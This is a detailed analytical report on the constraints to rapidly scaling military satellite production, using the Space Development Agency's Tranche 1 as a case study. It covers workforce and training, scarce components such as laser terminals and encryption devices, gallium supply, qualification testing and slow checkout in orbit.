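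This calculation leaves out suppliers, and Amazon has 190 of them in Washington state alone. It also treats all workers as interchangeable, though their jobs differ. Technicians assemble and test the hardware. Machinists choose the cutting tools, set up the machines and notice when a cut is going wrong. Engineers decide whether a part slightly outside tolerance can fly.

Hiring more engineers may also mean hiring less capable ones. SpaceX accepted under 2 per cent of applicants for engineering jobs in 2025. If several satellite makers tried to triple their staff at once, they couldn't all be that selective. Moving people between companies would help the one that hired them and slow the one they left.

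### Can AI replace experience before robots replace workers?

Forethought's tenfold estimate for AI-directed labour includes large gains from giving ordinary workers expert guidance. In a satellite factory, an AI system might show a technician which cable comes next, check the connector with a camera and warn that a screw is loose. An experienced colleague could then supervise more people.

There is some evidence from factories that overlaying instructions on a worker's view of the job helps with assembly. In *Why Every Organization Needs an Augmented Reality Strategy* (2017), Porter and Heppelmann describe a Boeing study in which trainees assembled a section of aircraft wing with about 30 parts in 50 steps. Trainees with overlaid instructions took 35 per cent less time than those with ordinary drawings, and the number of inexperienced trainees who did the job correctly the first time rose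 by 90 per cent. But engineers had prepared the instructions in advance, and the trainees did not have to diagnose anything unexpected.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) measures the effect on experience more directly, though in office work. It covers more than 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom received suggested replies from an AI system. The suggestions raised productivity by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among novices, but the most experienced agents gained little. Agents with two months of experience and the AI performed as well as those with more than six months and no AI. The system had learned from a huge number of past conversations, whereas a satellite maker that has built 42 satellites has far fewer examples, especially of rare faults.

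AI guidance can probably substitute for knowledge of procedures much better than for manual skill. Suppose a new technician needs a year to become fully productive, half of it to learn procedures and half to develop manual skill. If AI guidance cut the time spent learning procedures by 90%, training would still take about six and a half months. A tenfold gain in speed is even less plausible for an experienced technician, who already knows the procedures and spends most of the day carrying them out.

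The gains could be larger in fault-finding if the AI had complete records of every part and test. It could compare a strange voltage with thousands of earlier readings and suggest which connector to open first. A fair trial would give new and experienced technicians the same hidden faults, with and without the AI. It would count wrong repairs as well as time, because a novice who follows a confidently worded but wrong suggestion might damage a working satellite.

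Security rules make some of this harder. People who work on classified payloads need a security clearance, which the US government generally grants only to citizens, after a background investigation. The highest clearances have often taken more than six months in recent years. AI-guided training cannot shorten that wait, but a government could hire more investigators or let new workers start on unclassified parts. A factory could also build the satellite bus in an ordinary hall and keep the classified payload in a smaller secure area.

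Expert help would be most valuable in the secure area, but classified sites usually ban personal phones and cameras. A contractor would need government approval for the wearable cameras and microphones that Forethought imagines, and for the computers storing their recordings. It might also be unable to combine those recordings with data from its commercial line. Unless the government settled these rules before the surge began, the workers building the hardest part of the satellite could be the last to get the AI's help.

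## Materials and components that limit output

Even a factory with enough robots and trained staff can finish only as many satellites as its scarcest part allows, because each satellite of a given design needs a fixed number of every part. For the Space Development Agency, the scarcest parts have included laser terminals and encryption devices, and their late delivery helped delay the agency's first operational launch from September 2024 to September 2025. Money and automation could relieve some shortages, but others occur because a part needs government approval or a process that few companies know.

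### How one part can hold up a factory

Suppose suppliers deliver *S*ᵢ usable units of part *i* each year and each satellite needs *a*ᵢ of them. The most satellites the factory can finish in a year is

output = min(S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, …, Sₙ/aₙ)

where the factory's own assembly capacity counts as one of the inputs.

For example, if a factory can assemble 1,000 satellites a year, but each needs four optical communications terminals and suppliers deliver only 1,200, the factory can finish 1,200/4 = 300 satellites. Using robots to double its assembly capacity would not increase output. Doubling the supply of terminals would raise output to 600, unless another component ran out first. If there were encryption devices for only 500 satellites, the factory could finish only 500, and 400 of the 2,400 terminals would go unused.

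Parts that fail inspection reduce output. If one terminal in ten failed, output would fall from the original 300 satellites to 270. A supplier that expands in a hurry may make more faulty parts. SpaceNews reported in April 2024 that L3Harris had sued the component maker Moog over defects that L3Harris said could have caused the "catastrophic loss" of SDA satellites. Moog said it would defend itself, and the claim alone does not show that haste caused any defects.

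A state can also reduce the number of scarce parts in each satellite. With three terminals instead of four, the same 1,200 terminals would equip 400 satellites. SDA did this in October 2025, when it launched 21 Lockheed Martin satellites with three terminals each. Each was supposed to have four, but one supplier, Tesat-Spacecom, had delivered 42 terminals and another, CACI, only 21, according to SpaceNews' *Optical terminals still a bottleneck in Pentagon's proliferated constellation*. Those 63 terminals would have fully equipped only 15 satellites. SDA's director told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the agency needs 16 or 17 satellites to complete each orbital plane, the ring in which satellites follow one another around the Earth. Using three terminals per satellite gave SDA enough satellites to complete the plane, but left the network with less capacity and fewer routes for data.

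In a large surge, some supplier will probably fall behind. Quitto-Dickerson (2026), in *Space Supply Chain Evidence Baseline*, a briefing for the US Office of Space Commerce, cites a July 2026 survey in which 85 per cent of the aerospace executives surveyed said they could support 1.25 times current production within 18 months. But 33 to 42 per cent said they could not or would not support three to four times current production on any timeline. If a satellite depended on five sole suppliers, and each had an independent two-in-three chance of being able and willing to triple its output, the chance that all five would do so would be (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent. Some executives who ruled out such an increase might change their minds if they got a better contract or if AI made expansion easier.

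### Why SDA ran short of terminals

A terminal's laser beam is about 1,000 times narrower than a radio beam. The terminal has to keep this beam on another satellite while both travel at more than 17,000 miles per hour, and even slight vibration can break the connection. Terminals therefore need precision optics, fine pointing mechanisms and reliable electronics, and suppliers had always built them in small numbers.

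SDA's next batch, Tranche 1, was to have about six times as many satellites as the demonstration batch, Tranche 0, but about ten times as many laser terminals, according to GAO's *Laser Communications* (2025). Its 126 communications satellites alone need 504 terminals, at four each.

To grow tenfold within SDA's two-year cycle, production of terminals would have to multiply by about 3.2 each year. At 2.2 times a year, the top of the range that Epoch's study of wartime production suggests, tenfold growth would take almost three years, and at 1.4 times a year almost seven. SDA was therefore asking its suppliers, without a war economy, to grow faster than most industries have grown in wartime.

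The expected date of the first launch changed several times. The reports in the table come from Defense News, DefenseScoop's *Space industrial base racing to meet growing demand for military satellites* and C4ISRNET.

| Date of report | Expected first launch | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | End of 2024 or early 2025 | Suppliers in financial trouble, including the terminal maker Mynaric |
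| December 2024 | March or April 2025 | Suppliers took about eight months longer than they expected to expand |
| March 2025 | Late summer 2025 | Late deliveries, with encryption devices and terminals still a problem |

In December 2024, executives at several of the Space Development Agency's main contractors told DefenseScoop that they had mostly solved the supply problems and would meet the new date, but they missed it by about five months. A state planning a surge should therefore treat its suppliers' promises with caution.

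Terminals were still scarce in April 2026, more than four years after SDA ordered the satellites. "The throughput is not there yet," its director said. By October 2026, SDA had completed four of ten planned Tranche 1 launches and had 84 of the satellites in orbit, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*. It had hoped to finish all ten in about ten months. Parts shortages contributed to the delay, as did a government shutdown, a software fault and a pause in rocket flights.

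*Strengthening America's space supply chain* (2026), by the accounting firm PwC and the Aerospace Industries Association, is the most detailed recent study of these shortages. It attributes the terminal shortage to a small number of suppliers and a fragile supply of the parts they need. It incorrectly says that SDA launched Tranche 0 two years late. According to GAO's dates, the first launch slipped by seven months, from September 2022 to April 2023.

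Some people in the industry doubt that supply is the real problem. Chuck Beames, chair of the SmallSat Alliance, an industry group, says in Breaking Defense's *The space supply chain is getting stretched* (2026) that investors are waiting for the government to order satellites. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute thinks suppliers may not want to expand for plans that aren't fully funded. Mynaric's financial trouble gives this view some support. But clear demand was not enough for SDA, whose terminals were late even though it had placed its orders and published its two-year schedule.

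SDA has approved four terminal suppliers: CACI, Tesat-Spacecom, Skyloom and Mynaric. According to the Journal of Space Commerce, Rocket Lab's purchase of Mynaric narrows this market further. Rocket Lab also builds satellites for SDA, so rival satellite makers may worry that it will put its own terminal orders ahead of theirs. But an owner with more money could also expand Mynaric's factory, which Mynaric struggled to do alone.

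The example constellation would need 8,000 laser terminals, four per satellite, and then 1,600 a year for replacements. Analysys Mason, a consultancy, has forecast that all users together would deploy just over 8,000 between 2023 and 2033. That forecast presumably leaves out the terminals SpaceX makes for itself, because SpaceX alone now launches thousands of satellites a year. SpaceX has shown that a company can mass-produce laser terminals, though SDA can't easily use its terminals.

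### One approved maker of encryption devices

SDA's satellites pass data to one another, and each needs a device that encrypts the data. The National Security Agency has to approve the device's design. In December 2024, SDA's director at the time said that only one company could make the approved devices for this kind of network.

Because only one company makes the devices, the constellation can grow only as fast as that company can produce them. A rival with an empty factory and skilled staff could not add to the supply until the NSA had approved its device. SDA responded to the shortages by allowing several extra months to build satellites in later tranches, which makes its schedule more realistic but does not increase the supply of devices.

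### Other parts with few makers

The Aerospace Industries Association and PwC found a serious lack of capacity for nine specialised components, some of which have three or fewer qualified American suppliers (Breaking Defense, *Capacity gap for 9 specialized components gnarls space supply chain*, 2026). The table lists some of the tightest supplies PwC describes.

| Item | Use | Supply |
|---|---|---|
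| Space-grade switchgear | Controls electrical power on the satellite | Waits of up to 27 months |
| Valves | Control propellant and pressurised gas | Buyers often get quotes from three companies or fewer |
| Aerospace carbon fibre | Satellite structures, tanks and motor casings | Three major US suppliers, minimum wait of six months |
| Carbonised-rayon fabric | Reinforces rocket nozzles | Three major US suppliers |

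An ordinary factory can't simply take over production of space-grade components. Satellite switchgear, for example, must work without the moving switch found in a household circuit breaker, or any other moving parts, and must survive radiation and extreme temperatures. Few companies want to make such products in small numbers. The number of American valve manufacturers fell by 11 per cent between 2010 and 2022, even as the space industry grew.

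Radiation can also corrupt data in a chip or destroy it, so satellite makers buy chips designed or tested to withstand it. General Dynamics says in SpaceNews' *Military space programs confront hidden supply constraints* that it often has to buy these parts far in advance. PwC compared the prices of development kits, which engineers use to try out designs on programmable chips. The median kit for space use cost $23,805, about 104 times as much as an ordinary commercial one. Kit prices are only a rough guide to chip prices. PwC attributes much of the extra cost of space-grade parts to testing and paperwork, which a supplier has to pay for even if it sells very few parts.

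Most satellites in large constellations also need thrusters to reach their orbits and stay there. Breaking Defense's *Space supply chain gaps* (2025) lists propulsion as one of three main shortages, along with laser terminals and hardened electronics. Many electric thrusters use xenon, and Russia and Ukraine produced a large share of the world's supply before the 2022 invasion disrupted it. SpaceNews reports that the disruption didn't halt any satellite programmes. Engineers can also design electric thrusters for other gases, such as krypton, so a shortage of propellant is probably easier to avoid than a shortage of thrusters.

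For missile-tracking satellites, the infrared sensor may be harder to get than any part of the bus. In February 2026 Boeing announced a new production line for these sensors, partly to equip 12 satellites due in 2027. SDA's Tranche 2 alone is to have 54 tracking satellites. Boeing's investment shows that a company can add capacity when it has an order, but supplying a constellation of hundreds might require several such lines.

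A space-based interceptor would need a seeker to find its target and, in many designs, a solid rocket motor to reach it. If the United States ordered thousands of these interceptors while tripling Patriot production, they would compete with ground-based missiles for both components. Boeing is already trying to triple its output of Patriot seekers, and PwC found that missile production dominates the supply chain for carbon rocket nozzles. Each nozzle combines several heat-resistant materials, each with its own small group of suppliers.

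New factories also need transformers and switchgear for their power supply. One construction company gave PwC data showing waits of well over a year for electrical equipment, and 130 weeks or more for some items. In December 2023, nothing on its list had taken longer than a year. PwC expects demand from the AI industry to lengthen these waits, so the early stages of an AI boom might delay new satellite factories.

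### Gallium and germanium

Gallium arsenide is a semiconductor used in solar cells, microwave circuits and devices that produce or detect light. Germanium is used in efficient solar cells and infrared lenses. A satellite contains little gallium or germanium, but its manufacturer may have no quick substitute for either.

China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to CSIS figures that Quitto-Dickerson cites. Chinese exports of the raw metal fell by 94 per cent in 2025, and exports to the United States almost stopped. By May 2026, the price of gallium outside China had more than tripled since the start of 2025.

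China has required licences to export gallium and germanium since August 2023, and it banned their export to the United States in December 2024. In November 2025 it suspended that ban until 27 November 2026, but it kept a separate ban on sales to American military users. An American company building military satellites therefore can't rely on Chinese gallium or germanium even when commercial firms can get them.

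The higher price matters much less than whether the metal is available. SDA puts the average cost of its communications satellites at about $14 million each. If a satellite contained $1,000 worth of gallium, tripling the price would add only $2,000, a negligible amount. But if the solar cell maker had no gallium, satellite production would have to stop or switch to another kind of cell. Silicon cells need neither metal, but they produce less power from the same area, so the satellite would need larger panels and probably other design changes.

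American rules could worsen the shortage before they ease it. Executive Order 14415 makes it harder for contractors to get waivers for certain foreign materials. It also requires the Pentagon to find faster ways to test and approve new domestic and allied sources. If the stricter waiver rules take effect before the new sources are ready, contractors will have fewer suppliers.

### Ways around a shortage

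Engineers can often redesign a satellite to use fewer scarce parts, as Lockheed did with its three-terminal satellites. The government can sometimes solve the problem by asking for less. Dirk Wallinger, the head of York Space Systems, told DefenseScoop that requests for proposals sometimes set performance levels for a subsystem that only one supplier can meet, often by accident. AI could check each draft requirement against every supplier's catalogue and show officials which ones only one supplier can meet. This would take very little time and require no new factories.

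Redesigning late in the programme is riskier because engineers have to test the new version. Defense Daily reports that York keeps several suppliers for some subsystems through early design so it can switch if one falls behind. York finished Tranche 1 early, which is consistent with the approach working.

GAO found that some suppliers could reuse commercial components in SDA's laser terminals, while others had to develop a different product. SDA's terminals must use a specific kind of signal, and its standard requires only 2.5 gigabits per second, while some commercial terminals transmit 100. SDA chose the lower rate partly because Pentagon encryption rules do not support higher ones. The standard also keeps changing, and contractors described the latest version, for Tranche 3, as "revolutionary" and said it might require new hardware.

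Even parts the industry considers ordinary can cause trouble. SDA's director said the satellite buses in its first deployment "were supposed to be a commodity, and none of them were". Commercial suppliers also update their products often, and a new version may need new approval.

The Space Force is now taking substitution further by buying from companies that already mass-produce whole satellites. In May 2026 it awarded SpaceX $2.29 billion for the backbone of a separate military data network, with a working prototype due by the end of 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *BAE to design Space Force RF terminals for space data layer*. That would take less than two years, whereas SDA took about three and a half years from its Tranche 1 contracts to the first launch. If SpaceX meets the date, that would be good evidence that a state can avoid the terminal shortage by accepting a commercial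 design. It would be weaker evidence for tracking satellites, which need an infrared sensor that can follow a missile, because Starlink doesn't need one.

SpaceX also avoids many shortages by making its own parts. Other firms are copying this by buying their suppliers. Voyager Technologies, for example, bought the thruster maker ExoTerra for $93 million. Buying a supplier gives the buyer first claim on existing output, but total output rises only if the buyer invests in more capacity. A company that instead starts making a part from scratch has to learn the process and qualify the part, which could take longer than waiting for the established supplier.

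Stockpiles could cover the gap while suppliers expand. In the earlier example, a factory able to make 1,000 satellites had terminals for only 300. A reserve of 2,800 terminals would let it run at full speed for a year, and the terminal makers might catch up in that time. But SDA's contractors have already had problems with stored parts. Wallinger described several cases in which suppliers' stock was the wrong shape or used the wrong interface. The suppliers had to redo the parts completely, at a cost to the government and to York.

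A two-year cycle makes this problem worse, because each new tranche may need a different part. Wallinger's solution is to buy standard buses early, since the same bus can serve several missions. Raw materials are even safer to stockpile. A gallium reserve would remain useful after a design change as long as the new design still used gallium, and it would be fairly cheap to store because satellites need only small amounts.

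### Money, automation, know-how and approval

Extra money helps most when a supplier knows how to make a part but has no reason to make more. One long-standing maker of pressure vessels told PwC that space work took up more than 30 per cent of its engineering team's time but brought in only a few per cent of its revenue, so it declined to bid again. A higher price might persuade it to return. AI that did most of the engineering and paperwork might too, because the company could then accept small orders without neglecting its main business.

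A large constellation also lowers the cost per satellite of adding suppliers. Qualifying a new supplier can cost millions of dollars, however many parts it makes. A $3 million cost would add $50,000 per satellite to an order of 60, but $1,500 per satellite to an order of 2,000. A state committed to building thousands of satellites could afford two or three suppliers for almost every difficult part.

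Automation would help where a supplier is short of workers or machine time. PwC describes a machine shop that spends an hour setting up for a batch of 12 to 15 large parts. In an eight-hour shift with one set-up, a robot that eliminated the set-up time would raise output by about a seventh, and one that kept the machine running 24 hours a day would roughly triple it. Automation could also help with metal finishing, such as anodising, which protects aluminium from corrosion. Some buyers found only two or three shops that could do the finish they needed, with waits up to four times the normal length. The quality of the finish varies with temperature, surface condition and other details that a well-instrumented machine might control better than a person.

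An industrial explosion would multiply general-purpose machines like these, but someone would still have to direct them to the factories that make terminals and infrared sensors. AI firms might do this for their own purposes. SpaceX has proposed a network of a million satellites to serve as data centres in orbit, which would probably need enormous numbers of laser links. At first these satellites would compete with military ones for the few terminals available. If SpaceX then built factories to supply a network close to that size, a military order for 8,000 terminals would be a small fraction of their output.

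Know-how is harder to buy. NASA has said that American suppliers of advanced carbon nozzle parts need to mature and that most of the best products come from abroad. Infrared detectors, which depend on delicate wafers, pose a similar problem. AI could help engineers find out sooner why a batch failed, but a new factory would still have to make several batches before anyone knew whether its process worked. If each batch took three months and the factory needed four batches, one after another, the work would take a year however many robots it had. Testing different versions of the process at the same time would shorten this if the factory had enough equipment.

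The encryption device needs government approval, and a state has more control over that than over physics or a foreign supplier. The government could pay a second company to develop a device, add NSA reviewers and use AI to look for weaknesses in the design. It would still need to be confident in the result, because a flaw could expose the entire constellation's communications. But these steps would cost very little compared with the $28 billion needed for 2,000 satellites at $14 million each, and the second company could seek approval years before anyone ordered the constellation.

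## Integration, qualification testing and checkout in orbit

A factory that has every part it needs can still produce satellites that don't work in space. When SDA launched its first 42 operational satellites in autumn 2025, it expected on-orbit checkout to take four to six months, but some was still unfinished in July 2026. AI might have caught some faults before launch, and automated factories could supply more test equipment. But some tests have to run for a set time, and some faults appear only in orbit.

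### What each test finds

Engineers usually test components before they assemble the satellite, because a faulty part is easier to replace when other equipment isn't in the way. They then test the whole satellite, checking before and after each test that everything works. Vibration usually comes before thermal vacuum, because shaking can crack a soldered joint that only separates when the metal shrinks in the cold. The durations in the table are rough and depend on the design.

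| Test | What engineers do | Faults it finds | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | Shake the satellite in three directions, as a rocket would | Loose fasteners, cracked joints | Minutes of shaking, days of preparation |
| Thermal vacuum | Heat and cool it in a chamber without air | Overheating, electronics that fail at extreme temperatures | One to several weeks |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Run all its equipment together in a shielded room | Equipment that interferes with a radio | Days to two weeks |
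| Radiation | Expose sample parts to gamma rays or particle beams | Corrupted data, damaged chips | Hours to months |
| Life | Run moving parts, batteries and thrusters for as long as the mission requires | Wear | Months to years |

Acceptance tests are gentler than qualification tests because the satellites that pass them still have to fly. Radiation and life tests damage or wear out the hardware, so engineers run them on samples that stay on the ground.

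Life tests are the hardest to shorten. At SDA's altitude of 1,000 kilometres, a satellite circles the Earth about 14 times a day, so its battery may charge and discharge about 25,000 times in five years. Engineers can run the cycles faster, but this may overheat the battery and cause wear that would not occur in orbit. A thruster that has to fire for 5,000 hours needs about seven months of continuous testing. Testing ten thrusters at once would give more confidence in the result, but it would still take seven months.

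### More chambers do not shorten a test

Suppose each satellite spends 10 days in a thermal-vacuum chamber. It might go through four cycles, each with a day at the hottest temperature and a day at the coldest, plus two days for pumping out the air and changing the temperature. The number of chambers needed is

chambers = satellites per year × days per satellite ÷ 365

Testing the example constellation's 400 replacements a year would take about 11 chambers in constant use (400 × 10/365). If each chamber were available only 80 per cent of the time, the factory would need 14. Testing all 2,000 satellites in one year would take about 55 chambers in constant use.

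An industrial explosion could help supply those chambers, which are mostly steel vessels, pumps and heaters. Engineers could also put several small satellites in one large chamber. Each satellite would still spend 10 days there, but this would matter little once production was running, because the factory could test many at the same time.

Failures can add much more time. If a connector fails on the ninth day of testing, engineers may have to open the chamber, repair the connector and start again. If the design is wrong, they may need months to change and requalify it. Using AI to prevent one redesign would therefore save far more time than installing a faster vacuum pump.

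### How SDA overrated its technology

Technology readiness levels give engineers a common way to describe how much of this proof they already have. GAO uses NASA's definitions, summarised here.

| Level | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles |
| 2 | A concept for using them |
| 3 | The concept's critical function, by analysis and experiment |
| 4 | A component or rough assembly that works in a laboratory |
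| 5 | The same in an environment like the real one |
| 6 | A prototype of the system or subsystem that works in such an environment |
| 7 | A prototype that works in the real environment |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified through tests |
| 9 | The finished system, proven on actual missions |

The flight software was at level 4 when Tranche 1 started, so it had worked only in a laboratory. The unplanned work of maturing it added to the delays.

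SDA nevertheless claimed that its tracking satellites had reached level 6 before Tranche 1 began and level 7 before Tranche 2. GAO found this was wrong. Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Sierra Space had not demonstrated a tracking satellite in low orbit before those tranches started, and L3Harris was still demonstrating its design. In July 2024 SDA rated Tranche 2 at level 8 and Tranche 1 at level 7, even though Tranche 2 was further behind in design.

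The problem arose partly because SDA rated the whole satellite as a single technology. A satellite with level 9 solar panels and level 4 flight software can't do its job until the software works, so a single high rating hides the part most likely to cause a delay. SDA also relied on informal ratings from its contractors, who had little reason to give themselves low ratings. A better assessment would rate the sensor, laser terminal and software separately and require test records for each. AI could help check those records in days, but somebody would still have to run any missing tests.

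### Connecting satellites to the ground

SDA added seven Raytheon tracking satellites to its original plan after receiving an extra $250 million to improve coverage of the Indo-Pacific region. Raytheon concluded that it could not write all the necessary software and still meet the launch schedule. In early 2024, before any of the satellites were built, the two sides reduced the contract to studies of a radio payload and of networking and encryption. SDA said losing the satellites did not affect Tranche 1's planned capability.

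AI-written code might have reduced Raytheon's workload, but the company had also misunderstood what the system needed to do. General Dynamics had a similar problem with the ground system. It thought its job was to integrate its own system and later connect it to the satellite contractors' systems, while SDA expected it to integrate the entire network. General Dynamics had also planned to reuse software that turned out not to meet military cybersecurity rules, and its estimate for that part of the work rose from $743,000 to $6.8 million.

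General Dynamics defined the main connections between its system and the five sets of contractor-built ground software, but the contractors implemented them differently. It now holds 22 working groups a week with the other companies to resolve the mismatches. The companies find the meetings useful, but commercial secrecy limits what they can share. For example, one supplier's contract with its previous customer prevents it from fully sharing its Tranche 0 experience with its new one.

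Late deliveries then left less time for testing. SDA launched the first Tranche 1 satellites in September 2025 before ground testing was complete, accepting the risk of finding some defects in orbit. The ground system had not completed its readiness review by October. A chamber shortage did not contribute to this delay. Doubling the number of satellite factories would have made it worse, because the ground system would have had more satellites to connect.

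SDA changed its approach for Tranche 3 by hiring Science Applications International Corporation for $55 million to integrate the work of the satellite and ground contractors. General Dynamics also recommends starting the satellite and ground contracts together. In Tranche 1, the ground contract began about three months after the satellite contracts. In Tranche 2, SDA finalized the ground contract 11 months after the satellite contracts, although it let work start earlier.

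### Laser links that had not worked in orbit

A missile-tracking satellite is of little use if its warning arrives too late, and even a long-range missile usually reaches its target in about half an hour. In Tranche 0, an operator told the satellite when to record, and sending a ten-minute recording to the ground could take several days. That tranche had only two ground stations and no working mesh network, in which satellites pass data along whatever route is available.

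SDA planned to solve this with laser links, but few of its contractors had made them work in space. By July 2025 only two of the four Tranche 0 contractors, SpaceX and York, had linked satellites from different manufacturers. Both used terminals from Tesat, so their success was weak evidence that terminals from different suppliers would connect. Tranche 1 relied mostly on terminal designs that had never made a link in orbit.

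The number of combinations grows quickly. With *n* terminal designs, there are

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

pairs of different designs to test. Four designs make six pairs, and eight make 28. Engineers can test many pairs at once on the ground, but to prove that the links survive the satellites' motion and changes in temperature, they also have to test them in orbit. In July 2026, SDA had still not joined its Tranche 1 satellites into one network, according to Aerospace America.

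Buying a mass-produced commercial network does not necessarily avoid this problem. The lasers on SpaceX's new military data network can't connect directly with SDA's, according to UA.News' *US Space Force considers 12–13 translator satellites*, which relays a Breaking Defense story. The 12 or 13 proposed translator satellites would carry equipment for both and cost $12 million to $14 million each, or about $144 million to $182 million in total. All the necessary changes could cost $1 billion.

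Five companies are already working on possible solutions. The Vanguard USA's *York details two Space Data Network task orders* reports that York has one order to demonstrate connections to SpaceX's network and another for early design work on a translator satellite. A common laser standard might be cheaper in the long run, but satellites already in orbit can't get new terminals.

### The first 42 operational satellites

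York Space Systems launched 21 satellites for SDA on 10 September 2025 and announced that it had contacted all of them and confirmed their health within hours. Lockheed Martin's 21 followed on 15 October.

Progress then slowed. SDA's director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that initial contact with both companies' satellites had taken longer than expected. This seems to conflict with York's announcement, unless York counted a basic signal from each satellite as contact and Sandhoo meant a connection good enough for testing.

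The satellites' temperatures in orbit also differed from what the thermal models had predicted, and operators had to take extra steps to control them. Thermal-vacuum tests should help engineers find such errors before launch, but a chamber only approximates the sunlight and the heat from Earth that a satellite receives in orbit. Propulsion problems made it harder to raise the satellites to their working orbits. Sandhoo said the satellites were working but not in the ideal orbits, according to Federal News Network's *SDA resumes satellite launches after months-long pause*. SDA also lost contact with one Lockheed satellite.

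SDA had planned ten monthly launches but made none between October 2025 and July 2026. In December it postponed the third launch to 2026 because of a software fault, Machi reported in *Software Readiness Issue Pushes Next SDA Launch To 2026*. Northrop had found the fault just before shipping its satellites to the launch site. In March, Sandhoo called the delay a "strategic pause" and expected launches to resume in May or June, according to Defense Daily's *Next SDA Tranche 1 Launches Likely In May Or June, Director Says*.

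Satellite faults explain only part of the nine months. A 45-day government shutdown stopped preparations for the next launch and left SDA with only a small team to help check the satellites already in orbit. A problem also briefly grounded SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in February. Still, Sandhoo said SDA had delayed launches to fix the known hardware and software faults.

Launches resumed in July with 21 more York satellites. By late August, their checkouts were progressing much faster than earlier ones (Jewett 2026, *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster*). York had also built one of the earlier batches, so the comparison suggests that its engineers and SDA had learned from the first attempt. However, the shutdown had also disrupted the earlier work, which could explain some of the difference. Earlier checkouts had lasted over ten months, so the new ones could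 be much faster and still miss the original target of four to six months.

Northrop's first batch launched on 10 October 2026, five days after an aborted first attempt (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*). In September, SDA said it aimed to launch the rest of Tranche 1 within six to eight months (Defense Daily, *Second Tranche 1 Data Layer Satellite Launch Weeks Away*). To finish by May 2027, the end of that period, it would need a launch about every five weeks, whereas the first four launches took 13 months. If the last satellites launched in May and needed four to six months of checkout, they would be ready between September and November 2027.

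Slow checkout also increases the number of satellites a state has to build. If *N* satellites have to be working at any time, and each lasts *L* years but spends the first *c* years in checkout, the state needs

r = N ÷ (L − c)

new satellites a year. With instant checkout, the example constellation needs 400. A five-month checkout raises that to about 436, and a ten-month checkout to 480. Cutting checkout from ten months to five would therefore save about 44 satellites a year, worth roughly $600 million at SDA's average price of $14 million each.

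### How long lessons take to reach the factory

SDA's method relies on engineers finding out how each batch behaves in orbit and using the results to improve the next one. If the results arrive after the factory has bought parts for the next batch, that batch will have many of the same faults.

In Tranche 0, for example, the contractor for one of the infrared sensors launched satellites without the software needed to process images on board, because waiting would have delayed the launch. One of the tranche's main purposes was to compare processing on the satellite with processing on the ground, but SDA did not load the software onto the first satellite until March 2025, almost two years after launch. By then, the contractor had ordered and received materials for later tranches, so it had much less freedom to change the design.

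The missing software mattered because processing is one of the least certain parts of missile tracking. A satellite in low orbit moves quickly over a changing background of clouds, land and sea, and its software has to remove this clutter without also removing a faint missile. Defense Department officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter was the greatest uncertainty in the tracking system.

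SDA replies that its Tranche 0 contractors showed several times that their software could suppress clutter for different kinds of target. Several later satellites use the same supplier for their sensors and software, so those results should help. But in Tranche 0 an operator chose when the sensors collected data. Tranche 1 satellites have to monitor continuously and issue alerts automatically, which creates many more opportunities for false alarms.

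The number of satellites a factory builds before it learns of a fault is roughly

satellites built = production rate × delay in learning

If a fault takes ten months to discover, a factory making 400 satellites a year will build about 333 with that fault in that time. A factory making 2,000 a year will build about 1,667, most of the example constellation. If an industrial explosion increased production tenfold without shortening checkout, a state could launch an entire constellation before it knew whether the design worked.

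A small pilot batch would reduce this risk. The state could launch 20 satellites and, while checking them, build the parts least likely to change, such as frames and solar panels. It would wait for the results before finalizing the design of the sensor or propulsion system. This would delay the full constellation by at most the length of the checkout, which could be far better than having to replace 1,667 satellites.

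SDA's fixed two-year cycle encourages contractors to postpone hardware fixes. One contractor told GAO that if it found a hardware problem in Tranche 0 too late to change Tranche 1, it would use a software workaround and fix the hardware in Tranche 2. That is reasonable for a minor fault but a poor solution for a weak thruster. The hardware fix also depends on the company winning a contract for the next tranche.

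### Ways to shorten testing

A factory making 400 satellites a year would need little more than one chamber, instead of 11, if it tested only one satellite in ten. Whether this is safe depends on the kind of fault, because a sample can miss rare ones. If 5 per cent of the satellites had bad soldering, a sample of 40 would have about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 per cent did, the chance would fall to about 33 per cent.

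A large constellation can tolerate a few isolated failures. SDA launches 21 satellites into each orbital plane, four or five more than it needs. If each satellite independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing more than four of the 21 would be about 0.3 per cent. A shared design fault is more dangerous, because it could disable all 21. A state could therefore reduce routine acceptance tests once production was stable, but it should be much more reluctant to cut qualification tests of a new design.

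Engineers can also avoid building a separate test model by qualifying the first satellite that will fly. They shake it harder than an ordinary production satellite, but for less time than they would shake a test model. If the test damages it, they lose a satellite they had planned to launch.

Automated fault diagnosis could shorten checkout, because much of that work consists of sending a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Suppose a satellite has to complete 60 steps, each requiring one contact with the ground. If engineers take a day to study each result, checkout takes 60 days. If software could evaluate each result immediately and the satellite had four contacts a day, checkout would take 15 days.

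Having many identical satellites makes diagnosis easier. If one battery runs hotter than the other 20 in its plane, that satellite probably has a fault, but if all 21 run hotter than expected, the thermal model is probably wrong. Diagnostic software might have helped SDA during the shutdown, when it was short of staff. But AI can't diagnose a satellite that isn't in contact with the ground, and Sandhoo told Aerospace America that a limited number of ground entry points had slowed the work. More ground stations might have saved SDA as much time as better software.

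Simulation could help most with connections between different companies' systems. The government could require each satellite maker to deliver a software copy of its satellite long before the hardware is ready. General Dynamics could then connect these copies to its ground system, while an AI sent them unusual commands and simulated lost connections. This would probably have exposed many of the mismatched interfaces, since they involved data formats and instructions. It would also have shown Raytheon sooner what its satellites had to do without help from the ground.

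Such a simulation would work less well for the thermal and propulsion faults, because the first satellites behaved differently from the models. Now that SDA has measurements from orbit, engineers can correct those models for the next batch. The corrections will help more if the next batch uses the same design, which is another reason to keep the bus unchanged for several tranches.

A state can also launch early and fix the software later. If checkout takes four months and the missile-tracking software will be ready in three, launching first wastes almost none of the satellites' working lives. But the wait for Tranche 0's processing software used up nearly two years of a five-year life.

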